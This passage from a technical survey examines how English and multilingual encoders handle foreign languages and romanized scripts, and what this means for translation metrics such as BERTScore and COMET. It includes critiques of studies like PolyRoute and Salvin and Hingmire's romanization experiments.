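The second test supports that interpretation. Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a linear classifier to identify each word's part of speech from the encoder's embeddings, without changing the encoder. As a baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag. The table shows the percentage of correct tags, again for the large versions.

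| | Tokens in RoBERTa's training data | Baseline | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 40.3 million | 90.7 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| **German** | 37.8 million | 82.0 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| **Hindi** | 1.6 million | 89.4 | 80.6 | 94.3 |
| **Arabic** | 249,700 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 95.5 |
| **Greek** | 169,900 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 95.4 |

In Hindi, Arabic and Greek, looking up each word's usual tag in a list worked better than using RoBERTa's embeddings. The larger model also wasn't always better. In Spanish, the base version of RoBERTa reached 97.7%, well above the large version.

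Blevins and Zettlemoyer nearly closed the gap by fine-tuning the encoders on tagged text. RoBERTa's average deficit against XLM-RoBERTa (base versions) fell from 12.5 points with unchanged encoders to 2.65, and its Hindi accuracy rose from 77.3% to 94.4%. BERTScore does no fine-tuning, so the 12.5-point gap is a better guide to how an English encoder would behave in it.

### How closely transfer followed the foreign text

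For RoBERTa-large, accuracy in the part-of-speech test had a Spearman correlation of 0.674 with the amount of text in a language. Accuracy correlated less strongly with grammatical distance from English, at −0.304. The correlation with the amount of text was only about 0.3 for BERT and 0.131 for T5, another English model. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute the weaker correlations for BERT and T5 to tokenization, since both models replace much non-Latin text with unknown-token symbols.

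These correlations don't prove that the stray text caused the transfer. Languages that are common on the English-language web also tend to use the Latin alphabet and share vocabulary with English, which would help an encoder anyway. Retraining the same models on purely English text would test directly how much ability they lose. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest this but doubt that anyone could clean a large corpus completely. They did find tens of millions of Spanish tokens in RoBERTa's training data, so its success in Spanish is not evidence of transfer from English alone.

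### Shared spelling

An English encoder can process some foreign words as if they were English. Names, numbers and web addresses look the same in many languages, and Spanish words such as "hospital" and "animal" match their English equivalents in spelling and meaning. Identical spelling can also mislead the encoder, as with the Spanish words "red" ("network") and "once" ("eleven"). The surrounding words help distinguish these meanings only if the encoder has learned enough Spanish to use them.

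An encoder trained on two languages does not need vocabulary pieces that both languages share. Researchers once thought that such pieces, including numbers and names, made multilingual encoders work by pulling the embeddings of different languages together. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) trained encoders on pairs of languages. Those with a separate vocabulary for each language averaged 71.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, slightly better than the 70.4% for those with a shared vocabulary. This finding does not cover an unmodified English encoder, which learned most of its embeddings from English and must build every foreign word out of them.

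### Structure that carries over from English

Artetxe and colleagues also asked whether the inner layers of an English model would work for a language they had not been trained on. They took four steps:

1. They trained a BERT-style model on English Wikipedia.
2. They froze all its layers and learned a new set of token embeddings from Wikipedia text in a second language.
3. They put the English embeddings back and fine-tuned the layers on an English task.
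4. They swapped in the second language's embeddings and tested the model in that language.

The model was competitive even though it never saw a labeled example in the second language and its inner layers never trained on text in that language. On the sentence test, where guessing gives about 33%, the basic version averaged 67.8% over 15 languages. A version that also learned new position embeddings, which encode word order, and had random noise added during fine-tuning averaged 70.0%. The paper's best model trained on all 15 languages together averaged 70.5%.

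Contamination can't easily explain these results. Blevins and Zettlemoyer counted 44 tokens of Swahili in English Wikipedia, yet the transferred model got 62.5% of the Swahili items right, compared with 55.6% for a jointly trained multilingual model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces. The layers evidently learned something from English that was useful in Swahili. It was probably more about meaning than grammar, because when Artetxe and colleagues moved models from other languages into English, the models retained knowledge of word meanings better than knowledge of grammatical agreement.

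Two later papers found limits to the method. *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021) found that a multilingual model built around a frozen single-language model beat a standard multilingual model on three of five tasks, but updating all the layers worked better still. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) tried the same approach on XLM-RoBERTa. In every experiment, the model with new embeddings learned from scratch did much worse than the unmodified encoder, perhaps because XLM-RoBERTa keeps different languages or scripts in different regions of its embedding space.

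The English layers became useful in Swahili only after 250,000 training steps on Swahili text had produced suitable embeddings. Someone who runs BERTScore on Swahili with roberta-large skips that training, so the layers receive embeddings of English word fragments. The study shows what an English encoder could do after adaptation, which is much more than it can do as downloaded.

The results also show that an easy test can hide a failure. With new position embeddings, the Hindi model did reasonably well on the sentence test, at 61.1%, but the same pretrained model scored 19.3 out of 100 on question answering, where it had to locate the answer in a paragraph. Sorting news articles by topic was even easier than the sentence test, and the simplest models tended to do best at it, probably because a few keywords are enough to identify the topic.

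### A script the encoder has never seen

In *Unknown Script*, Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024) tested six encoders that had not been trained on Amharic, which has its own script. They fine-tuned each encoder on 1,750 Amharic sentences, once in the original script and once in Latin letters, and measured how well it identified parts of speech.

In the Amharic script, English RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.82, while English BERT and multilingual BERT reached only 0.24 and 0.23. In Latin letters, all three scored between 0.82 and 0.86. RoBERTa probably did better in the Amharic script because its byte-level tokenizer gave it a distinct sequence of tokens for each word to learn from, while the other two received mostly unknown-token symbols. But preserving the spelling is not enough by itself, since CANINE, a multilingual encoder that works on single characters, reached only 0.21 in the Amharic script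 and 0.19 in Latin letters. The encoders also differed in training data and size, so Tufa and colleagues could not isolate the tokenizer's effect.

RoBERTa scored 0.82 after fine-tuning. This shows that an English encoder can learn to label Amharic words from examples, but not that its embeddings were good for Amharic beforehand.

### PolyRoute: support messages in twelve languages

The most recent comparison, *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, November 2026), tests classification. Models had to route customer messages to one of three departments: billing, technical or other. The department names and descriptions were always in English, so a model had to match a message in Tamil, for example, with an English option.

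Khan and K S's "root model" is ModernBERT-large, an English encoder, with a small component on top that scores the options. The multilingual model has the same design but a different encoder, which Brom and Weigang (2026) identify as mmBERT-base in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. According to *mmBERT* (2025), its developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens of multilingual text. Khan and K S ran both models as released, without fine-tuning them on the task's data. The table gives the percentage of messages that each model routed correctly. Hinglish, Spanglish and Arabizi are Hindi, Spanish and Arabic mixed with English, all written in Latin letters.

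| | Messages | English root | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All native-language text** | 322 | 61.2 | 77.3 |
| Spanish | 28 | 68 | 64 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 27 | 44 | 56 |
| Arabic | 28 | 32 | 89 |
| **All romanized and mixed text** | 156 | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Spanglish | 47 | 94 | 87 |
| Hinglish | 58 | 74 | 79 |
| Arabizi | 51 | 88 | 73 |

The multilingual model was clearly better on native-language text. The English root did better on romanized and mixed text, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.134). Its lead came entirely from Spanglish and Arabizi, since it trailed on Hinglish. Results for single languages are even less certain. For example, the root led in Spanish by only one message out of 28.

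The mixed messages contain a lot of English. One Hinglish example reads "refund status update karo, bank statement me kuch nahi dikha raha", which asks for an update on a refund because nothing shows up on the bank statement. A reader who knows no Hindi could still route it to billing from the English words. One of the Arabizi examples is entirely in English and begins "Random crashes on mobile app". The English probably explains why the root got 88% of the Arabizi messages right but only 32% of those in Arabic script, which is no better than guessing. Khan and K S warn against treating a high score on mixed text as multilingual competence.

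Even the native-language messages contain some technical terms in Latin letters. A Russian example about a broken web page includes "404", "CSS" and "CDN". As with news topics, a few keywords are often enough to determine the answer. A classifier that only counts words and character sequences reached 91.9% after training on the task's own examples. Changing the order of the three departments also changed 37% of the root's answers, compared with 8% for the multilingual model. A language model wrote all the messages, and no native speaker checked them.

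PolyRoute therefore provides little evidence about evaluation metrics. Routing a message requires identifying only its topic, but a metric has to distinguish a good translation from a bad one on the same topic.

### English encoders inside BERTScore

No published study appears to compare human ratings with BERTScore from roberta-large or an English DeBERTa on Spanish, Swahili or Hindi output. By default, BERTScore takes roberta-large's embeddings from the 17th of its 24 layers. Zhang and colleagues chose that layer by testing on translations into English, so it may be a poor choice for other languages. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (2021) compared BERTScore with human ratings in eight languages, but it used single-language and multilingual BERT models. Only indirect evidence is available for English encoders in other languages.

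BERTScore normally compares two texts in the same language, which makes an unsuitable encoder hard to spot. When an output repeats a word from the reference, the encoder starts from the same token embeddings both times, so the final embeddings tend to be similar even if the encoder has learned nothing about the word. An output identical to its reference scores 1 with any encoder, even one with random weights. Since good translations usually share more words with the reference than bad ones, BERTScore could agree somewhat with human ratings even in a language its encoder has learned nothing about.

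chrF++ gets the same benefit from shared spelling without an encoder. An encoder is worth using only if it also recognizes different words with the same meaning and separates similar words with different meanings. In Swahili, *daktari* and *tabibu* both mean "doctor", while *atakuja* means "he or she will come" and *hatakuja* means "he or she will not come". A metric that relies on spelling will tend to score the second pair above the first.

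**Spanish** is the most favorable of the cases considered here. RoBERTa was trained on plenty of Spanish text, and its tokenizer splits Spanish words only a little more than English ones (1.67 tokens per word against 1.32). BERTScore with roberta-large probably recognizes many common Spanish synonyms. Roberta-large would still be a strange choice, because multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa were better at predicting Spanish words and identifying their parts of speech, and nothing suggests that roberta-large would agree better with human ratings.

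**Swahili** also uses the Latin alphabet and produces no unknown tokens, but RoBERTa's training data contained about 800 times less of it than of Spanish. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not test Swahili, and Artetxe and colleagues' good result depended on new embeddings, which roberta-large lacks. Unless a test shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that a roberta-large BERTScore for Swahili mostly measures shared spelling, with some help from names and loanwords.

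An English-only encoder receives **Hindi in Devanagari** as fragments of characters. RoBERTa predicted such fragments well, but its embeddings were less accurate than a simple word list for identifying parts of speech. The English root in PolyRoute also did worse on Hindi than the multilingual model. Users have little reason to expect roberta-large to recognize a Hindi paraphrase.

The same reasoning applies to deberta-xlarge-mnli, although Blevins and Zettlemoyer, Tufa and colleagues, and Khan and K S all tested other encoders. The model's extra training on English sentence pairs plausibly explains its advantage on English output, but would not teach it Spanish, Swahili or Hindi vocabulary.

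**Romanized Hindi** is the hardest case to judge. Blevins and Zettlemoyer give a single count for Hindi, so the amount of romanized Hindi in RoBERTa's training data is unknown. An English encoder can handle the English words in a mixed sentence, which often indicate the topic, but the Hindi words may determine what the sentence says about it. *Refund mil gaya* means that the refund has arrived, and *refund nahi mila* means that it hasn't. An encoder that handles "refund" but not *nahi* ("not") could give a high score to a translation with the opposite meaning.

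## The same language in its native script and in Latin letters

Many speakers of Indian languages type in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala et al., 2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized. An evaluation metric for a chatbot in these languages therefore has to work on both scripts. Converting a translation from one script to the other is also a good test of a metric, because the words stay the same and the score should too.

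### COMET before and after romanization

Salvin and Hingmire (2026) ran this test on COMET-22 in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*. They used IndicMT Eval, a dataset of English sentences translated into Gujarati, Tamil, Malayalam, Marathi and Hindi, with 1,400 segments per language. Annotators had already rated every translation using MQM, a protocol in which raters mark each error. The researchers then used IndicXlit, a neural transliteration program, to rewrite the translations and references in Latin letters. They left the English sources unchanged and gave each romanized translation the same rating as its native-script original.

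The table gives the mean COMET score (0 to 100) and the segment-level Spearman correlation with the ratings, computed within each language.

| | Score, native script | Score, romanized | Change | Agreement, native script | Agreement, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarati** | 85.70 | 70.61 | −15.09 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| **Tamil** | 84.88 | 77.72 | −7.15 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| **Malayalam** | 84.08 | 70.07 | −14.01 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
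| **Marathi** | 71.92 | 72.94 | +1.02 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| **Hindi** | 71.75 | 68.32 | −3.43 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

Agreement fell by 0.19 to 0.39 in all five languages, and each drop was statistically significant. Individual scores could also change a lot. The COMET score for one Malayalam sentence, which raters gave 25 out of 25, fell from 94.4 to 56.2 when only the script changed.

A larger drop in mean score did not always come with a larger drop in agreement. Gujarati's mean fell by twice as many points as Tamil's, but Tamil lost more agreement. COMET ordered the Marathi translations much less accurately in Latin letters than in native script, yet their mean score hardly changed, so averages alone would not reveal the problem. Salvin and Hingmire propose a rescaling method, COMET-QN, that removes the differences in average score, but it cannot restore the lost agreement because rescaling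 does not change the order of the translations.

### Why bad Marathi translations gained

The Marathi mean rises slightly overall, but it changes in opposite directions for good and bad translations. The next table groups the Marathi segments by how severe the annotators judged their errors to be. It leaves out 142 segments without errors.

| Severity of errors | Mean change in COMET | Segments |
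|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.72 | 69 |
| Low | −1.90 | 86 |
| Medium | +0.73 | 184 |
| High | +1.08 | 258 |
| Very high | +2.63 | 661 |

One translation that received 0 points out of 25 rose from 36.6 to 62.7. The median change over all 1,400 segments was −0.21, so large gains for a minority of poor translations raised the mean.

Salvin and Hingmire attribute the gains to lost spelling distinctions. Romanization drops Marathi's marks for a final breath sound and for nasal vowels, which makes every translation look more like its reference. This may contribute to the gains, but Hindi also marks nasal vowels, and its mean fell.

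A simpler explanation is that COMET became worse at distinguishing good translations from bad ones. Its scores would then move closer together, rising for bad translations and falling for good ones. Nearly half of the Marathi segments were in the worst category, so the rises could outweigh the falls. If so, the other four languages should show the same slope from good to bad translations around a lower average. A breakdown by severity in those languages would test this.

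### Trained metrics lost the most

Salvin and Hingmire ran the same test on five other metrics, including BLEURT, which is a trained metric like COMET. Each cell shows agreement with the ratings before and after romanization, and the best metric after romanization is in bold.

| | COMET | BLEURT | BERTScore | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarati** | 0.590 → 0.341 | 0.522 → 0.339 | 0.438 → 0.375 | 0.339 → 0.340 | 0.401 → **0.407** |
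| **Tamil** | 0.629 → 0.240 | 0.563 → 0.377 | 0.459 → **0.412** | 0.320 → 0.286 | 0.410 → 0.408 |
| **Malayalam** | 0.651 → 0.460 | 0.596 → 0.443 | 0.566 → 0.529 | 0.470 → 0.409 | 0.542 → **0.549** |
| **Marathi** | 0.487 → 0.278 | 0.443 → 0.286 | 0.354 → **0.313** | 0.261 → 0.256 | 0.292 → 0.307 |
| **Hindi** | 0.422 → 0.230 | 0.381 → **0.294** | 0.274 → 0.214 | 0.202 → 0.204 | 0.224 → 0.217 |

The first chrF value for Tamil is a correction. The paper gives −0.312 for chrF and 0.410 for TER, a sixth metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into its reference. chrF should correlate positively with quality and TER negatively, so the two values were almost certainly swapped.

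COMET agreed best with the ratings in every language before romanization, but it was not the best in any language afterwards. BLEURT's agreement with the ratings also fell a lot, by 0.09 to 0.19. BERTScore's fell by only 0.04 to 0.06, about as little as that of the surface metrics. In Malayalam, BLEU's agreement fell more than BERTScore's.

Salvin and Hingmire conclude that the encoder is at fault, since the metrics that use one lost the most. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore uses an encoder too. More likely, romanization hurts trained metrics more. COMET's regressor was trained on translations in standard scripts, and COMET also compares the translation with the English source, where shared spelling helps little. BERTScore compares two romanized texts, so it still benefits from the spelling they share.

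The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the three metrics differ in their encoders as well as their training. Running BERTScore with COMET's encoder, before and after the training on ratings, would separate the two causes. For now, the finding applies most clearly to trained metrics and doesn't show that all encoder-based metrics fail equally on romanized text.

### How much of the change comes from the script

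The annotators saw and rated only the native-script translations. Salvin and Hingmire acknowledge this, but argue that romanization did not damage the translations or invalidate the ratings, because every metric would then have lost agreement, and the surface metrics lost very little.

Stable surface metrics don't rule out transliteration errors as part of the cause. IndicXlit is deterministic, so it should spell a given word the same way in the translation and in the reference. If it misspells a word, it misspells both copies, and chrF still counts a perfect match, but COMET has to interpret the misspelled word. Salvin and Hingmire did not measure how accurately IndicXlit romanized their data. The published figure is for the opposite direction, from Latin letters to native script, where its first choice is exactly right for 60.5% of words. That figure understates its quality, since many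 words have several acceptable spellings.

The old ratings are reasonable for testing whether COMET still recognizes a faithful translation after a change of script. Testing how well COMET predicts the opinions of people who read the romanized version would take new ratings, because those readers might find some sentences ambiguous or oddly spelled.

Salvin and Hingmire's most prominent figure, that script accounts for 22.9% of the variance in native-script COMET scores, has a more serious problem because it doesn't separate script from language or translation quality. They split the segments into two groups, Hindi and Marathi (both in Devanagari) and the other three languages, and divided the variation between the group means by the total variation. But annotators gave the worst severity grade to 1,196 of the 2,800 Devanagari segments (43%) and only 528 of the other 4,200 (13%), so lower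 COMET scores for Hindi and Marathi were warranted by the quality of the translations.

The share fell to 1.5% after romanization, but this doesn't prove that script was responsible, because a metric that has become worse at detecting errors will also show a smaller gap between good and bad groups of translations. The 22.9% thus mixes the effects of script, language and translation quality. The comparisons within each language don't have this problem, since they use the same translations in both scripts.

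The evidence about the mechanism is also incomplete. Salvin and Hingmire trace the damage to XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, which COMET-22 uses. Romanization increased the token count by 15% in Gujarati, 41% to 48% in Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam, and 78% in Tamil. Tamil lost the most agreement, but Gujarati had the largest drop in score despite the smallest increase in tokens.

To explain the Gujarati result, they also measure how predictable each text is to BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual language model. Romanized text was much less predictable in all five languages. Text can be hard for a model to predict because of how the tokenizer splits it or because the model saw little such text in training, and this measure can't distinguish the two. The tokenizer is probably part of the cause, but the experiment does not isolate it, since nobody changed COMET's tokenizer while keeping the rest fixed.

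Salvin and Hingmire also tried to recover the lost agreement by training a program to predict a segment's native-script COMET score from its romanized score and the measures of tokenization and predictability. Tested on a language left out of its training, the program recovered 17.1% of the loss on average, with results ranging from 38.6% for Gujarati to −20.3% for Marathi, where it increased the loss. Its inputs include measurements of the native-script text, and anyone who has that text can avoid the loss by running COMET on it directly.

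### Typed spelling varies

Transliteration programs produce much more regular text than people do. Pant and colleagues romanized their Nepali data with fixed rules, which give each Devanagari word exactly one spelling. The rules keep a final vowel that people usually omit, so Nepal becomes *nepala*. They also give the same spelling to some words that Devanagari spells differently. The words for "also" and "water" both become *pani*, and "three" and "tin can" both become *tina*. In a sample of 1,233 sentences, 13.8% of the running words had shared spellings like these.

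People who type Nepali or Hindi in Latin letters follow no agreed standard. The Hindi word for "not" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*, sometimes in messages from the same person. IndicXlit spells words consistently, so BLEU and chrF found nearly the same matches as before romanization. But if a chatbot writes *nahi* and the reference has *nahin*, BLEU counts a mismatch. The stability of surface metrics under machine romanization is therefore a best case for text that people type.

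*Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026), a comparison of models on romanized Nepali, uses chrF++ because character sequences tolerate variant spellings, and BERTScore because variants of a word are expected to have similar embeddings. These reasons don't show that the metrics work. Character matching can't distinguish a harmless variant from a different word. For example, *nahi* contains the character pairs *na*, *ah* and *hi*. It shares two of them with its variant *nahee*, but also two with *wahi* ("that very one"), a different word that gets a higher score because it is shorter. An encoder could do better, but only if its training data contained enough of these spellings in context.

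*Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) found that machine-made training text needs varied spellings for a program to recognize the language of informally romanized text. It is hard to predict from Salvin and Hingmire's experiment how well COMET would work on romanized text typed by people, because their spellings vary more than IndicXlit's. However, some of those spellings may also be more common in the web text XLM-RoBERTa was trained on.

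### When copied English gets the top score

Sharma and colleagues studied romanized text written by language models. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5-flash and Qwen3.5-35B to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They had no romanized references, so they compared each answer with the English original, using BERTScore with multilingual BERT and the cosine similarity from BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder that gives each text a single embedding.

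Qwen sometimes returned the English answer unchanged, including for 16 of the 142 Telugu answers. Gemini often used the native script where it should have used Latin letters. At least one native-script character appeared in 24 of its Telugu answers, and some had entire paragraphs in that script. The table shows how BGE-M3 scored each kind of output.

| Output | Similarity to the English answer |
|---|---|
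| English copied word for word | 1.000 |
| Romanized text with paragraphs in native script | 0.80–0.84 |
| Genuine romanized Telugu from Qwen (average) | about 0.67 |
| The same word or phrase repeated until the length limit | 0.38–0.72 |

Copied English got the top score because answers were compared with an English text, and identical texts score 1 with any encoder. This rewarded closeness to the English text when the task was to write something else. Across Qwen's answers, BERTScore correlated at 0.955 with the share of English words. Even an empty answer scored about 0.42, because multilingual BERT's embeddings all point in broadly similar directions and Sharma and colleagues did not rescale the scores.

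Copied English text scores low when the reference is romanized. In Pant and colleagues' study, 54% to 92% of the outputs resembled English instead of Nepali before fine-tuning, and the models' chrF++ scores against romanized references were only 10 to 14. After fine-tuning, the scores were 29 to 31. Copied English can score higher on code-mixed text, in which writers combine two languages in a sentence, because the reference also contains English words. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for such text, warns that BLEU can score output in only one of the languages too highly.

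COMET can give substantial credit to a translation in the wrong language, even when the reference is in the right one. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes a test in which researchers swapped one system's translations of the same English text into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so that COMET-22 received, for example, a Ukrainian translation instead of a Russian one. COMET-22 could still score the swapped translation far above an empty output or a random sentence in the right language. The researchers recommend running a language identifier first and giving a score of 0 to any output in the wrong language.

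Sharma and colleagues applied a similar rule, giving 0 to empty answers, exact English copies, endless repetition and any answer containing native-script characters. This lowered Gemini's Telugu average to 0.630. They state that the average would have been about 0.82 without the invalid answers, close to GPT-5.5's 0.794. By their own figures, it would have been about 0.76, since 25 of the 142 answers scored 0. Leaving out the failures would still have made Gemini look much more reliable than it was.

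The rule is also severe, because an answer with one stray Telugu character gets the same score as a blank one. Reporting the rate of each failure next to the average score of the valid answers would separate the two kinds of problem.

### What the native speakers' ratings can support

Sharma and colleagues then asked native speakers to rate 72 of the answers on a 12-point scale. The last two columns show the average metric scores over all the answers, counting failures as zero.

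| | Human rating (of 12) | BGE-M3 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 10.73 | 0.790 | 0.657 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 9.30 | 0.786 | 0.656 |
| **Gemini 2.5-flash** | 8.91 | 0.686 | 0.578 |
| **Qwen3.5-35B** | 4.48 | 0.641 | 0.587 |

Their headline result is that BGE-M3 underestimated the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude by a factor of 357. This is the difference in human ratings, 1.43, divided by the difference in cosine similarity, 0.004. The ratio has no meaning because ratings and cosine similarity have different units. Multiplying the human scale by ten would turn 357 into 3,570 without changing the metric.

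It is fairer to express each difference as a share of the range between the best and worst models. On this scale, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is 23% in human ratings and about 3% in BGE-M3 scores, so the metric makes the gap look about eight times smaller than the raters did.

Even that figure is unreliable, because the averages come from different samples. The metrics cover all 426 answers per model, while the raters saw only 72 answers in total, across four models and three languages. Sharma and colleagues chose many of the 72 because something had gone wrong in them, which is sensible for studying failures but makes the sample a poor guide to how good each model usually is.

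Each language also had only one rater, so it is unknown how much another speaker would have disagreed. Other work suggests the disagreement can be considerable. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized text that mixes Indian languages with English, annotators rated the text's naturalness on a three-point scale. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.615, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.905 for Gujarati but lower for Bengali and Tamil, and it generally fell as mixing increased.

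BGE-M3 ranked the four models in the same order as the raters, and BERTScore reversed only the last two. Some of that agreement comes from the zeros, which Sharma and colleagues assigned by rule rather than with either encoder. The study's firmest finding, which doesn't depend on the ratings, is that a metric comparing romanized output with an English text can score a complete failure higher than a real attempt.

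### How models represent two scripts of one language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, searched Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters for units (individual components of a layer) that are active mainly for one language. They searched once with text in its native script and once with the same sentences in Latin letters. They compared the two sets of units using Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

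The overlap between the sets of units for native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between those for romanized text and English was close to zero. Even removing accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. Different tokens could explain a low overlap in the first layers, but in the smallest Llama model the overlap was low even in the middle layers, where it peaked at about 0.3. The larger models still translated romanized text well, so they evidently understood it.

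A study of Serbian seems to show the opposite. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin script daily, and text converts exactly between them. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested 30 sentences on Gemma 3 models and also measured overlap as Jaccard similarity. The same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for paraphrases in the same script and about 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Overlap between the scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

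Karne compared all the features that a sentence activated, whereas Verma and colleagues selected units that respond to only one language. Their selection excludes most units that represent meaning across languages, so the result shows that models have units specific to each script but does not rule out a shared representation of meaning. The units that were active in both scripts carried the most information about a language's family, grammar and sounds.

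Web training data contains plenty of Serbian in both scripts, with standard spelling in each, but much less romanized Hindi, which is spelled in many ways. The Serbian result shows what is possible when both scripts are common in the training data, and may be too optimistic for languages where one script is rare or has no standard spelling.

Both studies used text generators, not the encoders inside evaluation metrics, so they can only suggest an explanation for COMET's losses. If an encoder also keeps the scripts partly separate, two romanized texts would still be comparable, as they were for BERTScore. Comparisons across scripts, such as between a romanized output and a Devanagari reference, would be less reliable. Until someone tests this, it is safer to use a reference in the same script as the output.

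### What training on code-mixed text changes

Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, built a set of 21,139 sentences to study encoders. Each sentence appears in English, in Hindi in Devanagari, and in a romanized mix of Hindi and English. The encoder receives a sentence in one form and must pick its counterpart in another from 11 candidates, so random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

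They compared XLM-RoBERTa with two versions that other researchers had trained further on code-mixed text. Hing-RoBERTa was trained further on romanized text only, and Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed on text in both scripts. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with each encoder's last layer.

| | XLM-RoBERTa | Hing-RoBERTa | Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to code-mixed** | 50.56 | 64.94 | 86.95 |
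| **English to Hindi** | 58.81 | 15.02 | 83.20 |
| **Hindi to code-mixed** | 38.37 | 26.19 | 72.88 |

Training on romanized text alone improved the match between English and code-mixed sentences but almost eliminated the match between English and Devanagari. An encoder adapted to Hinglish is therefore a risky choice for Hindi written in Devanagari. Training on Devanagari as well prevented this loss and gave the best results on all three tasks.

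The benefit of mixed-script training did not fully carry over to multilingual BERT, where accuracy from English to Hindi dropped from 74.87% to 41.81% even with training on both scripts. The benefit also depended on the layer. Averaged over all layers, Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed got 64.73% from English to Hindi, slightly less than XLM-RoBERTa's 68.61%. A metric that uses embeddings from a middle layer, as BERTScore often does, might not get the improvement seen in the last layer.

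Mazumder and colleagues also improved an existing encoder, Hing-RoBERTa, by training it to give the three versions of each sentence in their data similar embeddings. Its English-to-Hindi accuracy on held-out sentences rose from 15.02% to 69.11%. Much of the Hindi in these tests was machine-translated.

The task is also easier than evaluation, because the wrong candidates were entirely different sentences. An encoder can often pick the right sentence from its English words, as in PolyRoute's customer messages. Mazumder and colleagues found that English tokens in code-mixed sentences influenced every encoder far more than Hindi tokens did. This is a concern for metrics, because small Hindi words such as *nahi* often determine a sentence's meaning.

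*VakyArth* (2026), a benchmark of colloquial and partly code-mixed material in four Indian languages, gives a more encouraging result. On 416 examples, COMET-22 had a Spearman correlation of 0.860 with human judgments, compared with 0.792 and 0.788 for two newer trained metrics. COMET-22's correlation is far above anything in Salvin and Hingmire's experiment, but it combines four languages and five kinds of language use. If some of these groups contain much worse translations than others, a metric can reach a high correlation just by giving those groups lower scores. Agreement was highest where the errors were large and obvious. COMET therefore doesn't necessarily fail on informal language, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of Latin script.

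### Romanizing before scoring and romanizing before pretraining

Salvin and Hingmire gave romanized text to a metric whose encoder was trained mostly on standard scripts, and the metric's agreement with human ratings fell. They advise against romanizing text just to put all languages in one script. Other researchers recommend romanization, but they romanize the text used to train the encoder, so both its tokenizer and its layers learn from romanized text.

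In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained encoders from scratch on six languages, using the same documents in native script and in Latin letters. They tried two romanization programs. URoman reduces everything to basic letters, while UConv keeps more distinctions by adding accents. The table shows average scores over five tasks, such as classifying topics and finding names, for encoders trained on a single language.

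| | Native script | URoman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arabic** | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| **Hindi** | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| **Russian** | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| **Chinese** | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| **Average of six languages** | 79.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 |

Romanization made almost no difference for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. Vietnamese scores also fell little, even though URoman removes the language's tone marks. Chinese and Japanese scores fell more, since many characters in these languages share a pronunciation and become identical in Latin letters. Encoders trained on all six languages together followed the same pattern, averaging 76.9 for native script and 75.8 for romanized text.

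The two kinds of experiment differ because of their tokenizers. In Salvin and Hingmire's test, romanization increased the number of tokens because XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary had few entries for romanized Indian words. Ebing and colleagues trained new tokenizers on romanized text, and these generally needed fewer tokens per word than the native-script counterparts.

Romanized pretraining can also help with languages that an encoder has never seen. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 16 encoders, one for each combination of four sets of languages and four ways of writing them: native script, romanized text, phonetic symbols, and a cipher that shifts the romanized letters by a different amount for each language. They fine-tuned the encoders on three tasks. For languages absent from pretraining, romanized text gave the best average in 11 of the 12 combinations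 of task and language set, although the paper's abstract reports seven of eight settings. Romanization made little difference for languages that were in the pretraining data.

The cipher, which keeps the Latin letters but removes any resemblance between related words in different languages, helps to explain the gain. In one set of related languages with several scripts, the part-of-speech score for new languages was 0.767 with native script, 0.877 with the cipher and 0.884 with romanized text. Most of the improvement there came from familiar letters, which prevent unknown tokens. In name recognition, the same encoders scored 0.632, 0.677 and 0.715, so real romanization added more over the cipher than it did in part-of-speech tagging. Jung and colleagues link this extra gain to longer word pieces that languages share, such as the *ada* in "Canada" and its Korean equivalent, *kaenada*.

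These results are consistent with COMET's losses, but they don't show that a romanized encoder would make a good metric. Both pretraining studies fine-tuned their encoders on labeled examples of each task, and neither compared scores with human ratings of generated text. Their romanized text also came from programs, so an encoder trained on it might still struggle with the spellings people type.

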